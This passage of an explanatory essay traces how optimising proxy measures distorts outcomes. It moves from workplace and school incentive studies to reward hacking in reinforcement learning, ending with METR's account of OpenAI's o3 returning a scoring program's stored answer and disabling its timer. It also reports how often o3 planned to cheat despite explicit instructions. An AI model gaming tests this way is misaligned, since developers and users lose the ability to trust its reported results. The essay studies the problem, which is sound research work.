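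Suppose a company wants its support staff to solve customers' problems, but pays them for each ticket they close. Staff can also close more tickets by splitting one complaint into several. A unit of effort spent solving problems adds 1 to the objective (problems solved) and 1 to the proxy (tickets closed). A unit spent splitting complaints adds nothing to the objective and 2 to the proxy. The objective's weights are therefore (1, 0) and the proxy's are (1, 2). The staff's disutility from effort is half the sum of the squares of the amounts spent on each activity.

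If the company could pay for solved problems directly, staff would put one unit of effort into solving and none into splitting, and the surplus would be 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. When they are paid b per ticket, they put b into solving and 2b into splitting. The work is worth b and costs (b² + 4b²)/2, so the surplus is b − 2.5b².

| Piece rate b | Effort on solving | Effort on splitting | Value to the company | Cost of effort | Surplus |
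|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |

The most the company can get is 0.1, at b = 0.2. The angle between (1, 0) and (1, 2) is about 63 degrees and its squared cosine is 0.2, so the formula also gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

At b = 1 the company gets as much problem-solving as in the ideal case but is still worse off than with no incentive, because it pays 5 for work worth 1. The staff put in effort equivalent to 2.5 to earn that 5, so they would accept a salary 2.5 lower in return for the contract. Even with that saving, the company loses 1.5. Unlike the agent in the first worked example, the staff are residual claimants only on the proxy.

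In this example, splitting complaints neither helps nor harms the company. If each unit of splitting annoyed customers enough to cost the company 0.5, the objective's weights would be (1, −0.5), at right angles to the proxy's weights. The loss from splitting would then cancel any gain from solving problems, so the best rate would be zero.

The best piece rate depends partly on the units of the measure, so it does not by itself show how distorted the measure is. If the company counted tickets in pairs, the proxy's weights would be (0.5, 1) and the best rate would double to 0.4, but the angle and the surplus would stay the same.

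Risk reduces the surplus further. In Budde's version, the attainable surplus is multiplied by L/(L + rσ²), where L is the sum of the squared proxy weights, here 5. If rσ² is 5, the surplus falls from 0.1 to 0.05. A direct but noisy measure of the outcome can be worse than a precise proxy. If the company could measure solved problems directly, but with rσ² equal to 9, the attainable surplus would be 0.5 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.05, half of what a precise count of tickets would allow.

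The cosine formula works only when the tasks are independent and equally hard. Budde gives an example with objective weights (1, 0) and proxy weights (1, 1). The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the formula predicts a loss of half the surplus. If effort on each task makes the other easier, the actual loss can be only a quarter, because even an ideal agent would do some of the task that has no direct value. Budde concludes that the principal should compare the effort a measure produces with the ideal effort, since comparing the measure itself with the objective can be misleading.

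### Teachers who changed answers in Chicago

In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave geography students the answers to questions on a statewide test of basic skills to get a better performance rating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention the case in a footnote. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples* (2003), set out to measure how common such cheating was in Chicago's public schools, using pupils' answers to every question on the annual tests from 1993 to 2000.

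A teacher who changes answer sheets leaves two kinds of evidence. The class's scores jump, then rise very little or fall the next year, because the pupils never learned the material. The answers also show odd patterns, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions, or getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

Suspicious answers and unusual jumps in scores can each arise by chance, and in most classrooms the two were only weakly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with an unusual jump in scores rose steeply. Jacob and Levitt used the ordinary classrooms to predict how many classes would show both patterns without cheating, and counted the excess as cheating. They estimated that cheating happened in 4 to 5 percent of classrooms each year.

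The true figure is probably higher. When Jacob and Levitt altered six answers for half of the pupils in a class, their method detected the change less than 60 percent of the time. False alarms seem to be rare, since the method found no cheating when they put pupils into imaginary classes at random.

In 2002 the school district let the researchers test the method. A few weeks after the normal tests, more than 100 classes took another version under conditions that prevented teachers from cheating. The table shows the gains since the previous year, in the test's own units. The citywide average gain on the normal test was 14.3 in reading and 16.9 in mathematics.

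| Classes | Reading, normal test | Reading, retest | Mathematics, normal test | Mathematics, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gains without suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

In a random group of classes, the gain for both subjects combined fell from 14.5 to 12.2. Classes with large gains and normal answers kept nearly all their improvement, so the method could distinguish good teaching from cheating. The classes with suspicious answers and ordinary gains may have had weak teachers who cheated to hide their poor teaching.

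Cheating also increased when the tests became more important. From 1996, the district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 percent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it could replace the staff if the school did not improve. It also began to hold back pupils in some grades who failed to reach a minimum score. In classes one standard deviation below average, the first rule raised the chance of cheating on any one test by 0.43 percentage points and the second by 0.65, from a base of 1.1 percent. Strong classes, which were at little risk from either rule, showed no significant change.

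These incentives were modest, since neither rule changed teachers' pay and the district didn't replace the staff of any elementary school in those years. Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. Cheating was about 50 percent more common where teachers gave the test to their own pupils, and 65 percent less common in classes that combined two grades and so needed two different tests.

This is strong evidence that scores can rise without any learning, but it doesn't show how honest teachers divided their time. Jacob and Levitt cite other research that found schools shifting away from untested subjects, which is closer to what Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

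### Prizes for teachers in Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied a programme in western Kenya, where teachers were absent about 20 percent of the time. In 1998 a Dutch charity, International Child Support, picked 50 of 100 schools at random and offered prizes to their teachers for two years. The prizes, which included suits, tea sets and bed linen, were worth 21 to 43 percent of a typical monthly salary. Prizes depended on the school's average score in the district exams for grades 4 to 8 and on how much that average had improved.

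The charity had anticipated gaming. To stop schools from pushing out weak pupils, it counted everyone enrolled at the start and gave very low scores to those who missed the exam. To stop them from recruiting strong pupils, it ignored anyone who joined later. It also gave pupils its own exam, which had no effect on the prizes. By the second year, this exam consisted mostly of fill-in-the-blank questions, whereas the district exams were almost all multiple choice.

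| Outcome in the second year | Difference between prize schools and the others |
|---|---|
| Score on the prize formula | +0.215 standard deviations |
| Pupils taking the district exam | +7.0 percentage points |
| Score on the district exam | +0.14 standard deviations |
| Score on the charity's exam | −0.02 standard deviations |
| Headmasters reporting exam preparation sessions | +7.4 percentage points |
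| Pupils dropping out | −0.8 percentage points |
| Teacher attendance | +0.2 percentage points |

The changes in dropout rates, attendance and scores on the charity's exam could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for higher district exam scores is fairly weak. Three quarters of the teachers in a survey said they had assigned more homework because of the programme, but pupils' reports showed no difference.

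About two thirds of the gain on the prize formula came from getting more pupils to take the exam. Those who took it scored 38 on average, while the formula gave an absent pupil about 13, so each additional pupil who took it added about 25 points to the school's total. An extra 7 percent of all pupils took the exam, which raised the school average by about 1.8 points, while higher marks added only about 1 point. The rule that protected weak pupils had also given schools an easy way to improve their score. The advantage on the formula disappeared once the prizes ended.

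Nothing that Glewwe and colleagues measured got clearly worse. This case looks more like the support staff splitting complaints than the contractor who stops taking care, because the prizes produced extra effort, much of it on things that mattered more for the formula than for learning. But the estimates are imprecise, so moderate gains in learning are still possible, and the difference between the results on the two exams could be due to chance.

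A similar experiment in India had more encouraging results. Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman also found more exam preparation and no improvement in attendance, but pupils did better on unfamiliar questions meant to test understanding and in subjects that carried no bonus. Glewwe and colleagues could not tell whether the difference in results came from the countries, the tests or the design of the bonuses.

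### Secret inspections in Chinese factories

Many workplace studies find little loss of quality when firms pay for quantity. But workers in those studies often know that their employer can see the quality of their work, so they have reason to maintain it even if it doesn't affect this week's pay. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015), in *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, looked for jobs where this was not true.

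Researchers ran an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian province, who did simple jobs such as packing clocks and alarms. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but they checked at most 5 percent of the products and did not record who had made them. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every item and counted each worker's defects.

After a few hours of normal work, half of the workers got a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The rest got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then switched, so each worker could be compared with and without the bonus offer. The bonus averaged about 40 percent of base pay.

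| | Change in output | Change in defect rate |
|---|---|---|
| All workers | +16.2% | +72.4% |
| Workers with flat hourly base pay | +29.0% | +97.0% |
| Workers with piece-rate base pay | +3.7% | No significant change |

These changes are measured relative to the encouraging letter, which alone raised output by about 9 percent. The increases in the defect rate are proportional, so their cost to the firm depends on how common defects were to begin with.

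The model predicts this when tasks compete. The managers saw only the gain in output. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the published version of the study, also finds a statistically significant tradeoff only among workers on flat base pay.

In Hong and colleagues' model, workers who already earn a piece rate work close to their limit, so a further bonus changes little. The model also implies that these workers had already given up some quality for quantity before the experiment began, so the experiment doesn't show that piece rates protect quality. Firms also chose their pay systems to suit their main products, so the two groups of workers may have differed in other ways.

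### Why piece rates worked for windshields

Piece rates greatly increased output at the auto-glass company that Edward Lazear studied. Installers can rush and fit a windshield badly, which is a serious defect, but Hong and colleagues point out that installers at this company had to redo defective work at their own cost.

Suppose an installer earns $20 per windshield. A careful job takes an hour and never fails. A rushed job takes 45 minutes but fails one time in four, and a failed job takes an hour and a half to fix.

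| | Careful work | Rushed work |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per hour if the company pays for repairs | $20.00 | $26.67 |
| Earnings per hour if the installer repairs failures unpaid | $20.00 | $17.78 |

The piece rate is the same in both rows. When the installer has to repair failures, a rushed job takes 67.5 minutes on average, so rushing no longer earns the installer more. In the geometric version, the repair rule gives quality a weight in the proxy, which brings the proxy closer to the objective. The company can then use a strong incentive safely. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom noticed that manufacturing firms that used piece rates often monitored quality carefully.

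Other studies also suggest that how exposed workers are to the consequences matters more than how strong the incentive is. Tanjim Hossain and John List, two of the researchers behind the factory experiment, had earlier offered bonuses for quantity at one of the same factories, in jobs where managers could observe quality, and found that quality did not fall. When an economics journal paid its referees to submit their reports on time, the reports came in faster. The referees' recommendations to the editor, who knew who had written them, were no worse, but their anonymous comments to authors became slightly shorter.

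This comparison of separate studies is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied only who bears the cost of bad work. Punjab's "revenue plus" scheme for tax officials also showed that not every way of adding quality to the formula works.

A repair rule works only if the defect appears soon enough and the employer can trace it to the person responsible. A customer whose windshield leaks comes back, and the company knows who installed it. The clock factories did not record who had done which work. In Chicago, the gaps in pupils' knowledge appeared a year later, when the pupils usually had a different teacher.

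## How a learning system exploits a proxy reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer system improves at a task by trying actions and receiving a score for each attempt. The system's policy is its rule for choosing actions, usually a neural network that gives every possible action a probability. Training changes the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) describes a common version of this for language models. The policy writes several answers to one question, and a scorer gives each answer a number. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1, the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the adjusted scores are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. The program then changes the network slightly to make the fourth answer more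 likely and the others less likely, and repeats the process with other questions. Because the program uses only the scores, if the fourth answer did well by fooling the scorer, training reinforces whatever fooled it.

In a game, the number can be the game's score. In programming, it can be the share of automated tests the code passes. For conversation, developers often ask people to choose between two answers, many times over, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model can score far more answers than people could read. Yang and colleagues had another language model judge answers against a list of criteria for each question. These numbers are all proxy rewards. A learning system is reward hacking when it raises its proxy reward by means that do not serve the objective.

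### The boat that went in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by researchers Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a system that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players try to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

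The trained policy steered the boat into a lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20 percent higher than human players on average.

Google's AI laboratory DeepMind (2020) attributes the case to faulty reward shaping, the practice of giving a system small rewards on the way to a distant goal. Shaping is safe if the system loses as many points for going back as it gained for going forward, because a full circle then earns no points. In OpenAI's account, though, the points were the game's ordinary score and had not been added to help with training. That score had worked well enough for people because they wanted to win the race anyway.

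### When an incomplete proxy does unlimited harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when optimising an incomplete proxy must eventually hurt the principal. In their model, the world has several attributes, and the principal's utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The proxy covers only some of the attributes. A machine changes the world step by step to raise the proxy as high as possible.

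If this process settles anywhere, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the machine could reduce that attribute further and spend the freed resources on the proxy. The harm depends on how low each attribute can go and how much the principal cares about it.

The main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. For any given level of utility, the feasible states that exceed it must form a bounded set, so moving far enough in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. If an attribute missing from the proxy can also fall far enough, the machine will end up below any given level of utility. The boundedness condition holds, for example, if utility and resource use both add up across attributes, every extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and the utility gained by devoting more resources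 to any one attribute shrinks towards zero.

Suppose a news feed has two attributes, advertising revenue s₁ and users' well-being s₂, both measured from a reference level of zero. Resources are limited, so s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0. The principal's utility is −e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), but the proxy reward is revenue alone.

| Revenue s₁ | Well-being s₂ | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −3.1 |
| 0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| 1 | −1 | −3.1 |
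| 2 | −2 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −20.1 |

The first step raises utility because the feed started with too little revenue. After that, each additional unit of revenue adds less utility, and each unit of well-being lost reduces it more. At a revenue of 10, utility is about −22,000.

The theorem depends on both conditions, so it does not show that every incomplete proxy is ruinous. If well-being could not fall below −1, the machine would have to stop at a utility of −3.1, no worse than where it started. If utility were s₁ + s₂, trading one for the other would never lower it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the machine continues until the proxy can rise no further, whereas developers can stop training sooner.

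Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes does worse for its designer than one acting at random. For example, a coding agent that made random changes to an energy grid's software would struggle to get any of them accepted, but one that understood the grid well could find extreme ways to score highly. To rule these out, the designer would have to supply an impractical amount of information about their goals. Under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces value, much as stopping at the second row of the table would.

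### Proxies that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) precisely defines when a simplified reward is always safe to increase. It compares this proxy with the true reward, which measures the objective itself. A proxy is unhackable for a given set of policies if the two rewards never rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders. Within that set, raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward.

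For example, a robot might clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable as long as the robot makes a definite choice about each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which together are worth more to the owner.

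Even the safe version can fail if the robot cleans a room with some probability, rather than always or never. A policy that cleans only the attic, 60 percent of the time, has an expected reward of 0.6 under both the proxy and the owner's true reward. Another policy cleans the attic half the time and always cleans the kitchen. Its expected reward is 0.5 under the proxy, which gives nothing for the kitchen, and 1.5 under the true reward. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy, although the second is better for the owner.

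Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Over all stochastic policies, meaning those that may choose at random, an unhackable proxy must either rank every policy exactly as the true reward does or be trivial, giving all policies the same value. (A constant true reward would also do, but then the principal would not care what happened.)

Expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation, and small changes in the agent's action probabilities can shift these frequencies in any direction. Unless the proxy reward and the true reward point in the same direction, some shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

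Under the theorem, therefore, a proxy is hackable unless the angle between it and the objective is exactly zero. This standard is strict. A proxy one degree off would count as hackable, even though the principal would lose only 0.03 percent of the surplus by the cosine formula for a distorted performance measure.

Skalse and colleagues show that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when the policies are restricted to a finite set whose members differ in what they do. All the deterministic policies in a finite environment form such a set, which explains the robot's first proxy. But restricting the set to policies that come close to the highest possible reward, or to those that are nearly deterministic, does not help, because policies in these sets can still shift slightly in every direction.

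A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. Under the definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if training would never compare them. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward would rank solving climate change below washing a plate, but nobody expects the robot to discover how to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a deliberately flawed proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

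### Proxies that stop correlating with the objective

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the reason a designer would choose a proxy, which is that it correlates with the objective under some ordinary behaviour the designer has in mind. The paper calls this behaviour the base policy. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the base policy did.

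In one simulation, a few self-driving cars helped to regulate motorway traffic. The objective was a short total commute, and the proxy was average speed. When cars drive roughly as people do, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But a policy trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stayed stuck.

The table gives the true reward in all five of their environments, each on its own scale. Higher is better, so −2.3 beats −57.4.

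| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Rewards speed, not short commutes | −2.3 | −57.4 | −0.9 |
| Pandemic controls | Omits political costs | −12.3 | −29.6 | −2.7 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | Puts the price of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Language model | Uses a smaller, less robust reward model | 16.4 | 9.2 | Not tried |
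| Watering tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.5 |

Most of these environments were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits familiar cases but don't show how often reward hacking happens.

Laidlaw and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage, which explains why a good correlation can fail:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

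Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations. The term χ² measures how far the new policy's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. It is 1 if the new policy keeps only half of the base policy's behaviour, and 4 if it keeps only a fifth.

Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy has risen by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen. The same rise in the proxy is weaker evidence of a rise in the true reward when the policy had to change more to produce it. The same problem appears in Baker's example of a mechanic, where a garage's bills can correlate with the value of its repairs until somebody pays the mechanic to raise them.

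This definition is much less strict than Skalse and colleagues' and closer to what people usually mean by hacking. However, it depends on the choice of base policy, and even a weak positive correlation is enough. It also excludes a policy that improves greatly and then loses most of the improvement, as long as it stays above the base policy. Several experiments below measure that kind of loss.

### The overoptimisation curve

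Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a policy learns to score higher on a reward model. Asking people to judge every version would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against a smaller model and measured the resulting quality with the gold model.

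They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy alone, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far the answers had moved from the original policy's, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies behave identically. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score:

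best-of-n: d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Here α describes the early gains and β how quickly they fade. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question. The gold score falls back to zero when d is 5, while the proxy score keeps rising.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

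For quality to fall, the reward model's errors have to get worse as the answers become more unusual. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep favouring length after it has stopped helping. Random error alone cannot explain the fall, because picking answers with higher scores would still improve quality, though by less than the rise in score. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, then an answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average is on average 1 point better.

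Larger reward models and more data raised the peak quality. A larger policy started better and gained less, but its quality peaked after almost the same amount of optimisation. The experiment compared only two policy sizes and left out one source of error, the difference between the answers people choose and what they want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a much larger gold model of 70 billion parameters. They asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the highest achievable gain grows roughly as

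√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about log M, moving the policy further brings no more true quality and risks losing some. More data helps slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40 percent.

The formula fitted the measured peaks closely, but for the smallest reward model, log M without the square root fitted almost as well. The data clearly rule out gains proportional to M. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a policy, so their results are weaker evidence of how reinforcement learning behaves.

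Yang and colleagues trained policies to answer medical and scientific questions, with rewards based on lists of criteria such as "well-organized". A cheap language model gave the rewards, and a stronger one from another company graded answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. With the largest policy, both judges' scores on medical questions rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2 percent near step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

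| Policy size (parameters) | Medical: best score | Medical: steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8 | 16.3 | 50.3 | 34.4 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | 23.2 | 63.2 | 41.6 |
| 8 billion | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |

These percentages come from the stronger judge. Comparing one best result with an average exaggerates the fall a little, but not enough to explain the science scores. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the larger policies' scores did not clearly fall further.

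Harsher grading alone would make the stronger judge's scores lower throughout, but it would not make them fall while the other judge's rose. The stronger judge is also a language model, however, so its errors could have changed as the answers changed. Checking answers against known correct ones avoids this problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a system trained to search for answers, with separate rewards for searching, citing sources and using the right format. At one point in training, the system's reward had risen to about 0.5, while the share of its answers that exactly matched the correct one had fallen from 26.8 to 19.9 percent.

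A model trained on a proxy reward often gets better at the intended task before it gets worse, but not always. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model got worse from the first checkpoints.

| Training step (of 476) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Each accuracy figure comes from only 84 questions, but the comparison of the model before and after training used 320 and leaves little doubt that training made its answers less accurate. Training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into right ones, while the answers gained citations and legal jargon.

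A proxy can also be wrong without doing harm. If it always overstates quality by the same amount, it still picks the best answer. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that the size of the error matters less than which behaviour it favours. It also cites Khalaf and colleagues' analysis of methods that choose among finished answers, which found that quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

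The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar declines even in methods that train a policy directly on people's choices, without a reward model.

### Deriving reward hacking from the multitask model

These experiments show that quality can fall, but they do not predict which aspects of it will suffer. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) try to predict this with Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model. They argue that any optimised AI agent will neglect what its evaluation leaves out, whatever its training method.

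In their version, a piece of work has N qualities, and the evaluation measures K of them, fewer than N. The agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all the qualities, with diminishing returns to each. It behaves as if it maximised a weighted sum of the qualities, with these effective weights:

measured quality: λ × weight in the evaluation + (1 − λ) × true value

unmeasured quality: (1 − λ) × true value

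Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the share of the agent's behaviour driven by the evaluation. The rest comes from the agent having absorbed what the principal wants. A quality's distortion index is its effective weight divided by its true value. Unmeasured qualities all have an index of 1 − λ, the lowest possible, so the agent puts too little effort into them.

Suppose an assistant has 66 units of effort to spend on three qualities. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it and is worth 1 per unit to the principal. Suppose also that λ is one half.

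| Quality | Weight in the evaluation | Effective weight | Distortion index | Effort | Ideal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant tone | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 49 | 22 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 22 |
| Admitting doubt | Not measured | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 22 |

The work is worth 12 to the principal, compared with 14.1 under the ideal division.

Wang and Huang point out that developers can calculate such an index before releasing a system, because they can inspect a reward model in a way that employers cannot inspect a supervisor's judgment. Developers would still have to estimate the true values, for example by surveying users or experts, and making those estimates is the hard part of the original problem.

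With a fixed budget, whether a measured quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities, because multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change how effort is divided. Wang and Huang's statement that a quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1 therefore also needs correcting. In the example, the dividing line is about 2.35, so accuracy gets too little effort even though its index is 2. The index can still rank equally valuable qualities by how much effort they will get, if effort is equally productive in each.

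### More tools and less coverage

Wang and Huang think that as agents get more tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, the number of qualities to check will grow faster than evaluation budgets. Each tool adds at least one quality, whether the agent uses it properly. Pairs of tools add more, such as whether the agent passes the right results from one to the other, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tools.

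Suppose every pair matters and the developer can afford to check two qualities per tool.

| Tools | Qualities | Checked | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 67% |
| 10 | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| 20 | 210 | 40 | 19% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 200 | 4% |

Coverage falls towards zero under these assumptions. Wang and Huang conclude that hacking grows worse without bound, but this does not follow. Their theorem shows only that incomplete coverage causes some loss, not that the loss grows as coverage falls.

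The paper's own model contains counterexamples. Suppose the square roots stay, λ is still one half, and the evaluation measures a single quality with an index of 2. With two other qualities, coverage is 33 percent and the principal loses 18 percent of the ideal value. With 100 others, coverage is 1 percent but the loss is only 4 percent, because the one overrewarded quality takes a small part of the total effort. If the evaluation measured nothing, the effective weights would be proportional to the true values and the loss would be zero, as under the flat wage.

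Coverage also treats all qualities alike. Most pairs of tools may hardly matter, and a developer would presumably check the important ones first.

A single overall score would cause no distortion if it weighted every quality correctly. Wang and Huang anticipate the objection that one overall score could cover everything, and reply that a single score measures only one dimension, however complex the reward model behind it. But the principal's objective in their model is also a single number. The distortion depends on the angle between the score and the objective, not on how many numbers the evaluator reports.

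### One budget of effort

The derivation assumes that all qualities compete for one budget, so anything spent on a measured quality is lost to the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allowed for tasks that help each other. Wang and Huang concede that qualities may be correlated, for example when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They say an imperfect correlation weakens the distortion but does not remove it.

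The problem could be much smaller if effort spent on the measured quality also improved the unmeasured one. In the example, if half of the effort spent on accuracy also helped the assistant recognise its doubts, the unmeasured quality would get the equivalent of 9 units instead of 1, even if the assistant divided its effort the same way. With strong enough links, the unmeasured quality could get more than it would under the ideal division in the original example.

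It is also unclear what the budget is. Wang and Huang identify it with computation, which is finite when a model writes an answer. But training changes what a model can do with the same computation. Both judges' scores rose in the early part of Yang and colleagues' curve, as one would expect if the model were learning skills that served both. The rise doesn't prove that it was learning them. The news feed also improved at first, with fixed resources, because it had started from a poor balance.

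The later declines do not seem to come from a lack of effort either. The legal model's answers grew by 86 words on average as they became less accurate, so it had not run out of space. When the developers of the search system doubled its maximum output length, the same collapse happened again, and *What Broke & Why* attributes the collapse to the structure of the reward. Both models seem to have learned to produce what the scorer counted, as the support staff did when they split one complaint into several tickets.

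Wang and Huang's model cannot represent this kind of behaviour because it assumes that every quality has some positive value to the principal. In the model, an agent can produce too much of something useful, but it cannot score well by producing something worthless. Wang and Huang give needlessly long answers as an example of their theory, but extra length has zero or negative value to a principal who wants short answers. Baker's geometric version handles such cases more easily because its weights can be zero or negative.

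The model therefore supports a narrower claim than Wang and Huang make. When qualities compete for limited effort, training on some of them will draw effort away from the others. Wang and Huang propose to test the claim about tools by giving the same AI model larger sets of tools and measuring the unscored qualities. A fair test would also need a copy of the AI model that had never trained on the score, because having more tools to choose from could make any agent's work worse.

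## Reward hacking by language models since 2025

Developers train language models on programming problems to write code that does what the user wants, but the proxy reward usually depends on passing automated tests. Since 2025, evaluators have repeatedly caught released models passing such tests without doing the task.

### OpenAI's o3 and the scoring program

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes several cases involving OpenAI's o3 model. In one, METR asked o3 for a program that would do a certain calculation as fast as possible. The objective was fast, correct code, and the proxy was the score from a program that timed o3's code and compared its output with the right answer. The code o3 wrote found the scoring program's own copy of the answer, returned it, and stopped the program from timing the work properly, so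 it was scored as correct and almost infinitely fast.

An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR, which ran the tests, suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could read the whole scoring function there. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran the model with different software on the two sets. The true rates may be higher, since each of METR's two methods for finding cheats missed some that the other caught.

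o3 did not seem to have misunderstood the task. When METR asked whether its plan for the fast program matched the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also added instructions to another task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces the results.

| Added instruction | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
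|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

With 20 runs per row, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so there is no clear sign that any of the instructions helped. METR also paid people to attempt its tasks and gave them a financial incentive to score well. It knows of only one who cheated in the way o3 did, although people occasionally cheated in simpler ways, such as starting the clock late.

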